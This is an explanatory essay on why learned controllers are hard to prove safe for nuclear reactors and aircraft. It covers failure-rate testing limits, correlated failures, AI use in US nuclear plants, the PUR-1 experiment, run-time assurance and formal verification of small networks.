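n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim to demonstrate | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | About 4,600 demands |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | About 46,000 demands |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | About 4.6 billion hours |

The last row is the usual target for an airliner's flight controls. One computer running day and night would need about 525,000 years to complete the test, and a thousand would need about 525. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this target would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

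They reached the same limit with a different argument. A person who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. That person would therefore have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing before giving it the same chance of lasting a billion more.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the wait. Each fix made the next bug rarer and so slower to appear. Extrapolating from an experiment on six programs, they estimated that testers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years just for the last bug they had to fix to reach the aviation target.

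Systems that seldom act are easier to test. Engineers could put a reactor's protection system through 46,000 simulated demands in 32 days, at one per minute. But the target for Sizewell B's protection system was one failure in ten million demands, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). Testing to that target at the same pace would take 88 years. A later British reactor design had a target a hundred times stricter.

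All these figures assume no failures. One failure raises the 46,000 demands to about 66,000 if the developers leave the system unchanged. If they retrain it, the count starts again. More cautious statistical methods require even more demands. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares a more conventional method with one that assumes the worst about whatever the assessor doesn't know. After a few failures, the cautious method required roughly ten times as many demands. Under some starting assumptions, a single failure meant that no amount of further testing would be enough.

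Poor records can make the result misleading. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides when to override a self-driving car. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions and four mistakes: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. They found that when a log records only the total number of mistakes, even assessors who try to use it conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Sorting the mistakes is also hard, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

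### What simulation adds

Computers can run tests much faster than real time. Ten thousand computers, each simulating a reactor at a thousand times normal speed, would complete 4.6 billion hours of testing in 19 days. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is right and whether the program that marks the results can detect wrong answers.

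Even a small doubt of this kind swamps the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some condition that makes the controller fail once every 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least

0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million hours

That is a thousand times worse than the aviation target, and running the simulator for longer does not reduce it. Only evidence from the real plant can, and that evidence accumulates only in real time. Developers may also train and test a learned controller in the same simulator, in which case a simulator error can both cause a fault in the controller and hide it from the tests.

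### Copies that fail together

Butler and Finelli calculated how much the reliability of a vote among three programs depends on the programs failing independently. In their example, each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. The chance that two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million if failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in 100 if they aren't.

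Identical copies of a network would fail together, as Ariane 501's two units did. Separately made versions do better, but they can still fail together. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One explanation Littlewood and Strigini give is that some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, and that two networks each fail in a tenth of those and nowhere else. Each fails once in 1,000 situations overall, so independence would suggest a joint failure once in a million. The actual rate is

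0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

or a hundred times higher. Training on the same data makes this worse. If the data contain no examples of a stuck relief valve, every network trained on them has to guess what to do about one, and similar networks may well guess alike.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would give 33%, since each question had three wrong answers. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Controllers are not language models, but a vote among three controllers is safer if they differ in more than their starting weights. A network trained on different data and a simple programmed rule,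 each with its own sensors, would be less likely to fail in the same situations.

### The case for learned control

These drawbacks matter because learned controllers can also outperform conventional ones. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song and colleagues found that a learned drone controller flew faster than conventional controllers, which plan a path and then follow it. They argued that the conventional method has to stick to its planned path even when the air or the motors behave unexpectedly, whereas training can reward getting round the course by any route. A learned rod controller might similarly deal with combinations of disturbances that no simple formula handles well.

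A controller may also be worth having if it is merely better than the people it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human failures are common enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Testing can show whether it does, because the failures are frequent enough to count. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 56.7 million miles. The comparison needed millions of miles rather than billions, though it is a company's study of its own cars, which combine learned and programmed parts.

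Defenders of learned control can fairly add that nobody can prove by testing that ordinary flight software fails only once in a billion hours either. Bishop makes this point about avionics in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* Littlewood and Strigini said, somewhat uncharitably, that the official position was to demand a tiny failure probability and then accept other evidence because nobody could demonstrate that probability. Still, Levy and Perl say there is no recorded airliner crash due to a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standards. That depends on what counts as a failure, since the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes did what Boeing had specified.

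Readable code, traced requirements, simple designs and long experience with similar programs give an assessor reasons to trust a program beyond its test results, although Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone has measured how much these practices improve safety. A neural network lacks most of this evidence, so its developers have to find substitutes, such as mathematical proofs about small networks or a simple monitor that takes over near a safety limit.

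## How far has learned software entered reactor control?

Owners of American nuclear power plants have mostly not had to prove a learned controller safe, because they have not installed one. Learned software spread quickly in their plants in 2026, but nearly all of it handles documents. Software for paperwork and maintenance finds, drafts and sorts information for people. Advisory software gives engineers or operators information about the reactor, and they take any action themselves. A closed-loop controller reads the sensors and moves the equipment itself, and learned software has rarely done this outside a simulator.

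### Paperwork and maintenance

In 2026 the owners of nearly all 94 American reactors were offered AI tools, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One of these tools, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) from the Californian company Atomic Canyon, answers workers' typed questions by searching the plant's own records. Nuclear Engineering International reports a six-month pilot whose early users included Constellation Energy, which owns 21 reactors. In August Atomic Canyon and industry groups announced that NIVA was available to the whole fleet, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). A competitor, Nuclearn, claims to have more than 65 American partners.

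Nuclear plants have a lot of records to search because they document their response to every problem, from cracked pavement to a reactor fault. IEEE Spectrum reported that the language models from both companies give their results to people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

Other developers use AI to write the documents. In a test by the US Department of Energy, software turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in a day, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. A team normally needs four to six weeks. People had already done the safety analysis, but the software could still have miscopied a limit or left out a condition.

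Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. He told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that it gets an expert 70 to 90% of the way, and that the expert must examine the result because "ultimately, you are responsible." If his estimate held for a 208-page application, the expert would still have 21 to 62 pages' worth of work to do, without knowing in advance where. She has weeks to check, unlike a missile crew, but the experiments on complacency suggest that she will check less carefully after the first few dozen pages turn out to be right.

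AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) opposes using language models for licensing documents. It also warns of a conflict of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that they want to power their data centres. A further risk is that if an applicant's language model overlooks a hazard, a similar model that summarises the application for the regulator's reviewer may overlook it too.

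Maintenance software can also affect a reactor without controlling anything. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe a hypothetical AI system that analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends dropping some of the work. In their example, the turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. Nobody would have classed the software as safety equipment, just as the owner of Browns Ferry did not class its network that way.

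### Advice about the reactor

Blue Wave AI Labs developed ThermalLimits.ai with the plant owners Constellation and Southern Nuclear. The program forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling-water reactor will come to its thermal limits, which cap the heat that any part of the fuel may give off. It won an innovation award from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Winter Conference*. If such a forecast shows one region getting too hot in a few weeks, engineers can plan a different control rod pattern. They have time to question the forecast, and the plant's instruments will eventually show whether it was right.

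An operator who has to act on advice within a minute is in a much weaker position. According to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, Argonne National Laboratory has developed a tool to help monitor and manage reactors, but no commercial plant was using it in April 2025. Richard Vilim, a senior nuclear engineer at Argonne, said that if a machine takes over some lower-level work, a plant need not replace a worker who retires. That would save money but leave fewer people who could do the work without the tool, as Bainbridge feared.

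The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, described AI as still having to move from research into operational use. A year later, AI was in operational use for searching documents, but the description was still fair for reactor control.

### The experiment at PUR-1

The strongest candidate for learned control of a real American fission reactor is an experiment at PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, about as much as four electric kettles. It dates from 1962 and has run on digital controls since 2019. In May 2025 it was the only facility with an NRC licence for a fully digital safety and control system, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025).

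Researchers wanted to adjust the power of Purdue's PUR-1 reactor without handing over its existing control rods, so they added another rod. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI ML for a Digital Twin of the Purdue Reactor PUR 1* (2025) shows this auxiliary rod with its own motor-driven actuator and guide tubes. The team finished installing and testing the equipment in May 2023. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) lists remote movement of the rod as complete by March 2026.

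Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) reports the main demonstration. It linked three sites in real time: Purdue's reactor in Indiana, high-performance computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. It also used a digital twin, a computer model that follows the real reactor. From Idaho Falls, the team calculated movements of the auxiliary rod and sent them to the reactor through a data platform called DeepLynx. They held the power steady and smoothed out small fluctuations without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand.

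The team did this in two stages. They began with what Idaho calls a digital control loop, which adjusted the reactor's power automatically. They then made the loop more autonomous by adding a model trained with reinforcement learning, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The learned model may have used the simulation to choose movements for the real rod, or it may have controlled only a simulated reactor while the ordinary loop alone moved the real rod.

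Some evidence supports the bolder reading. The loop that the team made more autonomous had just been adjusting a real reactor, and Idaho describes the result as "live autonomous reactor adjustments". According to slides that Idaho National Laboratory (2026) published in March, Purdue researchers also aimed to validate semi-autonomous control by experiment, with learned algorithms trained partly on PUR-1 data. But according to the release, the learned model was inside simulation software, and the ordinary loop alone would justify the word "live".

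Other accounts do not establish whether a learned policy moved the rod. The American Nuclear Society's *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports that the team applied a learned model "that simulates the interaction of physical forces". This describes the model differently but does not specify what the model moved. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes the adjustment as remote and automatic, which would be true whether or not a learned policy made it, and calls it a first for the United States rather than the world. The accounts therefore support the claim that software in Idaho moved a real control rod in Indiana, but not that a learned policy did. A log showing which program issued each rod command would settle the question.

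Even if the learned model did move the rod, it did so in a reactor that is easy to control. At 10 kilowatts, PUR-1 barely warms its fuel, so the controller does not have to handle the temperature changes that dominate the behaviour of a power station. The published task was to hold power steady, with no broken sensors or stuck rods.

The reactor's own safety systems could override the new system throughout. According to Idaho's release, the new system works alongside them and never replaces them. The Westinghouse plants separate control from protection in the same way.

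Engineers can add another safeguard by making the auxiliary rod weak. Most neutrons in a reactor appear the instant an atom splits, but about 0.65% appear seconds later, and these delayed neutrons slow changes in power. If a controller pulls the rod all the way out and this makes each generation of neutrons 0.1% larger than the last, power doubles roughly every 40 seconds, which leaves the protection system plenty of time. With a rod three times as strong, power doubles about every five seconds. Above 0.65%, the chain reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second. These figures are typical for uranium fuel, not measurements of PUR-1's rod. A weak enough rod limits the damage from any controller, learned or not, and engineers can know that limit without understanding the controller.

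### Model predictive control and ACORN

Idaho's ACORN project, which also uses PUR-1, takes a more cautious route to autonomy through a method called model predictive control. It has three parts, which Agarwal labels model, prediction and optimisation. The controller holds a model of the reactor. Every few moments it uses the model to predict what different series of rod movements would do, running faster than real time, and picks the series with the lowest score:

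score = Σ (predicted power − target power)² + r × Σ (rod movement)²

Here r sets how strongly the controller avoids moving the rods, and engineers can add a firm limit such as "predicted power must stay below 102%". The controller carries out only the first movement in the series, then measures the reactor again and repeats the calculation.

A model predictive controller searches for control actions while the reactor is running, rather than learning a policy during training as reinforcement learning does, so an engineer can read its objective and constraints. This avoids part of the difficulty of inspecting a neural network.

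ACORN applies its limits to the model's predictions, so the reactor itself can still exceed them. Suppose that power is at 90%, the target is 100%, and the model predicts that each notch of rod withdrawal adds 5 percentage points. The controller withdraws the rods by two notches. If each notch really adds 7 points, power rises to 104% and breaks the 102% limit, and the controller can correct the error only after the next measurement. ACORN's model can come from physics, data or both. A model learned from data is open to distribution shift. ACORN can also update its model during operation, so the version that engineers tested may not be the version in use a month later.

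Agarwal's team has tested ACORN on a simulated microreactor, a reactor small enough to transport, in which sealed tubes called heat pipes carry heat out of a steel block. The tests included changes in demand and failed heat pipes. For PUR-1, the team proposes some harder trials:

- a sensor that drifts or becomes very noisy
- an auxiliary rod that is not where the controller thinks it is
- false data from an attacker
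- a slow or blocked connection to the remote station, alone and together with false data
- a sudden disturbance of the chain reaction that nobody announced

Success in these would be better evidence than holding power steady. The blocked connection matters particularly for a loop spread over three states, because data traffic on even a single plant's network stopped the pumps at Browns Ferry. As of March 2026, the hardware tests were still in progress, and the team had not begun testing how human operators work with the system.

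The ACORN team also surveyed potential buyers and received 47 responses from reactor developers, control-system suppliers, universities and others. Most respondents had a professional interest in more autonomous reactors, but only 21%, or about ten, considered AI necessary for autonomous operation. The team concluded that it should sell ACORN mainly on cost and efficiency and offer AI as an explainable option. The sample is small, and respondents who think AI unnecessary may still find it useful.

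### Learned control of simulated reactors

Learned control has produced better results in simulated reactors. A team from the University of Michigan and Idaho National Laboratory worked on the Holos-Quad, a microreactor that fits in a shipping container, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NERS publishes report on machine learning and microreactors* (2025). The reactor's controller turns drums at the edge of the core, each with neutron-absorbing material on one side. The team compared learned controllers with standard PID controllers, which respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.

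*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that learned controllers followed changes in demand about as well as PID or better. As the researchers added more random noise to the power readings, the learned controllers kept a smaller error than PID and moved the control drums less. Using a separate learned program for each drum also worked better than using a single program for all of them, which could not learn to keep the core symmetrical.

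The simulator behind these results includes temperature and the build-up of xenon, a waste product that absorbs neutrons, but it treats the core as a single point with one power level. It therefore cannot show whether a controller lets power become lopsided, such as higher at the top of the core than at the bottom. Noise is also a mild sensor fault because it averages out over time, unlike the sensor drift that misled the controller in the earlier example of damaged fuel.

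In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write rod commands for a simulated reactor. The model has 360 million weights, far fewer than a leading chatbot. With 1,000 training scenarios, it brought the reactor to within 1% of the requested power in 6% of runs. With 100,000 scenarios, it did so in 92% of runs, and no run ended more than 10% from the requested power. The model also learned to rely mostly on moving a single group of rods, although its training examples covered four kinds of movement evenly.

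Adding data produced striking gains, but they fall far short of what a licence would require. The researchers tested each version in 2,000 runs, so a success rate of 92% means about 160 misses. Seeing no large errors in 2,000 runs gives 99% confidence only that they happen less than about once in 435 runs. Showing with the same confidence that they happen less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 46,000 runs without one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the task was a single step and that they did not test sensor faults or abnormal conditions. They recommend the model only as part of a larger system with independent checks. They also doubt that reinforcement learning suits reactors at all, because nobody can let a program learn safety by trial and error in a real plant, or simulate every rare event beforehand.

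Other groups report similar successes. The University of New Mexico (2026) used reinforcement learning to control a digital twin of a sodium-cooled microreactor. Argonne National Laboratory lists AI control of a simulated small reactor among the achievements of Prometheus, a programme with $60 million of federal money and more than $200 million in industry commitments. So far Argonne claims control only of a simulation, although POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) called Prometheus a "first-of-its-kind demonstration of an autonomous nuclear reactor driven by AI".

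Prometheus aims to halve operating staff. Its AI agents would manage routine tasks and alert a person to complex decisions. Bainbridge criticised a similar arrangement. The Department of Energy also hopes for less than 5% human intervention in normal operation, according to 404 Media. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the outlet that this aim, together with AI-written safety analysis, was a move away from human control and "unheard of" for safety-critical systems.

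She has a point about the combination, but a low rate of intervention is not new in itself. The Westinghouse rod controller already follows demand without the operator's help, and CANDU operators gave up their hand controls decades ago. Those operators could know in advance what the machine would do. A learned agent would take away more of their control if it left them just as little to do and they could not know its actions in advance.

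Learned controllers have run fusion machines, which heat hydrogen until its atoms fuse and use magnets to hold the hot gas, or plasma, in place. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a controller trained in simulation had shaped the plasma in a real machine in Switzerland by adjusting its magnetic coils thousands of times a second. If such a controller fails, the plasma cools and the reaction stops, though the machine may be damaged. Failures are much harder to contain in a fission reactor because its fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, as it did at Three Mile Island.

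### What regulators will accept

The Canadian, British and American regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does without people. This gives four regions:

| | People can check the output first | The system acts with little or no human help |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region one: searching plant records | Region two: adjusting the heating in an office |
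| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region three: helping to design or maintain safety systems | Region four: control and protection algorithms |

The examples in the bottom row come from the regulators, and those in the top row are only illustrations. PUR-1's control loop probably belongs in region two, because the reactor is tiny and has independent protection. The same program in a power station could belong in region four, so approving it for PUR-1 would not justify approving it there. The regulators similarly warn that software used to detect fires in an ordinary building may not work in a room full of safety equipment.

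The regulators' paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor official guidance, and its advice is fairly conservative. The regulators advise engineers to use the simplest technology that does the job, and warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. Engineers who do use AI may need simple conventional equipment next to it to stop unknown failures from causing harm, an approach that aviation engineers have developed and call run-time assurance. The regulators concede that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems.

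That is a serious admission in an industry that licenses plants partly on calculated risk. Engineers can still work around the missing number if independent equipment limits the harm:

accidents per year = (times per year the controller forces a shutdown) × (chance that protection fails each time)

Suppose the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. A learned controller that forces ten shutdowns a year would then cause an accident about once in 10,000 years, and one that forces a single shutdown a year would cause one about once in 100,000 years. Shutdowns are frequent enough to count, so the owner would soon know whether the controller was getting worse, without needing to know the chance that any particular decision is wrong.

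The method works only if the protection system is independent of the controller and equally reliable in every situation the controller creates. A sensor shared by both systems could undermine that independence. A learned controller might also lead the reactor into an unusual state, such as very uneven power, in which the protection system is less reliable than its tests suggest. The calculation would then still lack a number it needs, because the protection system's reliability in that state would be unknown.

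In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its own rules could cope with AI. The Southwest Research Institute's review for the agency covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found potential gaps in 71 guides. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, gives the eight categories:

1. Manual actions that the text takes for granted
2. Special computations
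3. Testing before and during start-up that may leave out AI
4. Habitable conditions in a plant that runs autonomously
5. Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
6. Software for critical applications
7. Support for radiation safety
8. Training and the design of equipment for human use

The first category bears most directly on responsibility. A guide may assume that an operator will open a valve without stating that a person must do it. If a learned controller opens the valve instead, the owner may comply with the wording while removing the human judgement the guide assumed. The NRC has to decide separately, through its licensing rules, whether operators' licences should change as a result.

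The institute recommended new guidance on subjects including data quality, tests for rare events and fail-safe design. An NRC working group then compared nine options and rated writing new regulations, changing nothing and relying on industry standards for AI among the least attractive. It preferred guidance suited to each subject. Dennis, who works for the NRC, acknowledged that without guidance both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

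Since then the NRC has changed its organisation and vocabulary more than its rules. Its *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry*, updated in November 2026, uses "super intelligence" for what the agency used to call artificial intelligence, including modest programs that sort written reports of plant events. The page calls the existing framework "generally sufficient", though some areas may need clarification. That may well be true for software that searches documents, but it is hard to reconcile with region four, where the agency and its partners admit they cannot quantify how often the component fails.

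The NRC appointed Caroline Carusone chief AI officer in June 2026 and is preparing a new AI strategy for 2027 and beyond, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. The agency's own AI tools include Microsoft's Copilot and an in-house program called SimplifAI, and Carusone wants them to save inspectors time on administration. She said that when a plant owner proposes to use AI, the agency needs to understand what the software does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail. The published experiments do not yet show how a learned rod controller could fail in a power station.

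## How are learned components limited and approved in aircraft and rockets?

Aviation engineers have two main ways to limit a learned component. They can put a simpler system beside it that takes over near a safety limit, or they can prove mathematically that the network never gives certain outputs. Backup systems of this kind have worked in research aircraft, and the proofs have worked on small networks. Neither method has yet led to a published approval for a learned controller in an airliner, and no rocket company has publicly documented using a learned controller where a mistake could destroy the vehicle.

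### A simple backup for a complex controller

The nuclear regulators' advice to put conventional equipment next to AI matches what aviation engineers call run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and at about the third shout an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

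The unreliable controller in this case was a person, but the same arrangement can supervise a neural network. Its standard form is the Simplex architecture, which repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller, such as a learned policy, outputs a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict where that command would leave it a moment later.
3. A switching rule tests whether a simple backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
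4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup's command replaces it.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which in words is

command sent = proposed command, if the predicted state is in the safe set; backup command, otherwise

The "safe set" contains only the states from which the backup can still prevent a failure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the car from reaching such a state, as well as from hitting the wall.

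The safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, so engineers can make it without understanding the network and can retrain the network without repeating it. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. If the backup brakes at every corner, for example, a car may be safe but unusable. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most work of this kind focuses on protecting the vehicle and does not check whether it can still finish its task.

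### How early the monitor must switch

Suppose that a learned controller is driving a car straight at a wall. The car's speed is v, its brakes can slow it at a rate a, and a delay t passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. To stop in time, the monitor must switch when the distance to the wall is still at least

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

With brakes that slow the car by 6 metres a second every second, and a delay of half a second, this gives:

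| Speed (metres a second) | Distance covered during the delay | Braking distance | Switch no later than | Time left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 m | 19 m | 26 m | 1.8 s |
| 30 | 15 m | 75 m | 90 m | 3.0 s |
| 60 | 30 m | 300 m | 330 m | 5.5 s |

A careful engineer would increase these distances. The learned controller might be accelerating the vehicle when the monitor decides to switch. If the vehicle gains 3 metres per second every second until the brakes act, the 90 metres become 98. If the distance sensor can also read 5 metres too high, the total becomes 103.

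The result also depends on the braking rate the engineer assumed. On a wet road the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres a second every second. A monitor that switches at 90 metres then leaves 75 metres for braking after the delay, and the car hits the wall at √(900 − 600), or about 17 metres a second. The monitor has followed its rule exactly, as the Patriot at Dhahran and Ariane 501 followed theirs. The engineer can assume the road is always wet, but then the backup will often brake when the learned controller is doing nothing dangerous.

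### Proving what a network will output

Unlike a monitor, which treats the network as a black box, formal verification examines the network's internal calculations. Researchers have tried it most often on networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a family of systems meant to replace the collision warnings in today's airliners, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters in advance and stored it in a table. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a table for horizontal maneuvers that engineers had thinned out by a factor of about 180 exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer cited by Christensen and colleagues has 512 megabytes of memory.

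Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table. The networks take in the speed and course of both aircraft and output one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. But compressing the table this way introduces errors, and an error could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a program that can prove statements about such networks. They tried it on 45 networks from an early ACAS Xu prototype, each with 300 units. One property requires a network to output "clear of conflict" in certain cases, such as when the other aircraft is far enough away. To check this, the program searches for a counterexample, here an encounter with a distant aircraft in which the network gives different advice. If the program proves that none exists, the property holds for every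 input in that range, including those nobody tested. If it finds one, engineers can examine that specific encounter.

A network with one input and two units is enough to show how the search works. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = a + b

Suppose y must never exceed 1. A thousand tests would support this without proving it, but checking two cases proves it because they cover every possible input. If x is at least 0.5, b is zero and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, a is zero and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

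Each case is easy because the network reduces to linear arithmetic once every unit is known to be on or off. But the number of cases can double with every unit, so the search grows exponentially, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. Reluplex splits a unit into two cases only if it has to, and often it does not. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent and then repairs the mismatches, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to the type of network common in image recognition.

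This let Katz and colleagues verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but these networks were still tiny. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst cases. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand units. They also describe an exact method for counting a network's failures that took hours on ACAS Xu networks and reached a 24-hour time limit on slightly larger ones.

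A proof also covers only the properties that someone specified. The 2017 study checked ten properties, and a network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them describes.

### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, set a stricter requirement: the system must agree with the table on every entry. They meet it with a "Safety Net", which they build and use as follows:

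1. Train a network on the whole table.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry that the network gets wrong, along with the right answer, in a list of exceptions.
4. In flight, check the list first, and use the network only if the situation is not on it.

A better network needs a shorter list, but even a poor network gives the right answers if the list is long enough. The team held back no data for testing, because the network only has to memorise a table that is already complete.

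They applied the method to HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that advise turns and changes of height. (One MiB is slightly more than a megabyte, and the number of exceptions follows from the other figures.)

| | HCAS: turns | VCAS: climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
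| Exceptions stored | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit in the memory of current aircraft computers. On a desktop workstation, each answer took less than 50 millionths of a second, and ACAS X needs only one answer per second. The list of exceptions makes up over 99% of the total size for VCAS, but the team expects a more compact format to cut it to about 20 MiB in total.

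The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. Real aircraft are almost always between points, and the system rounds to the nearest one. HCAS uses 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, a shift of 4.5 degrees misplaces the other aircraft by nearly 800 feet. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, used Reluplex among other tools to prove agreement across whole regions between the points, but only for a single pair of aircraft speeds.

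HCAS also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet a second, or about 118 knots, while the standards for the real system go up to 600. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries per network, and do not claim that their memory figures would apply at that scale. More fundamentally, the method needs a complete table of right answers. Nobody has one for a power station or a dogfight, where developers use learning partly because they don't know the best action in advance.

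### Learned agents in a real fighter

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, chose dogfighting as the first test for its Air Combat Evolution programme. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) says it started there because fighter pilots also have to master basic manoeuvres at close range before they move on to harder missions. Eight teams first competed in simulation, with programs that ranged from hand-written rules to networks that learned everything by trial and error. The programs also flew against experienced human pilots.

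DARPA and the US Air Force then moved learned agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that an agent controlled it on several flights against simulated opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. DARPA announced this in April 2024 and said the agents had started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finally met the other fighter nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour.

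Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could switch the agent off. DARPA said they had not needed to during the dogfights, but it did not say who won.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, beginning in December 2022. It could work much faster than Darlington's inspectors because it did not have to show beforehand that the agent was safe enough to fly alone. Safety pilots and the aircraft's own limits were there to contain mistakes, and there was no proposal to carry passengers.

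The flights showed that agents trained in simulation could fly a real fighter close to another aircraft, which many people had doubted. They provide little evidence about how often an agent makes a dangerous mistake. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, we could be 99% confident only that fewer than one flight in five needs an intervention. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A also did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Knowing the opponent's position made the agents' task easier than that of a pilot who has to find the opponent.

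A separate team put run-time assurance on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that blends two sets of commands instead of switching abruptly from one to the other:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin, and β sets how sharply the system reacts. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control when h is 3, about half when h is 0.7, and all of it when h is 0. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

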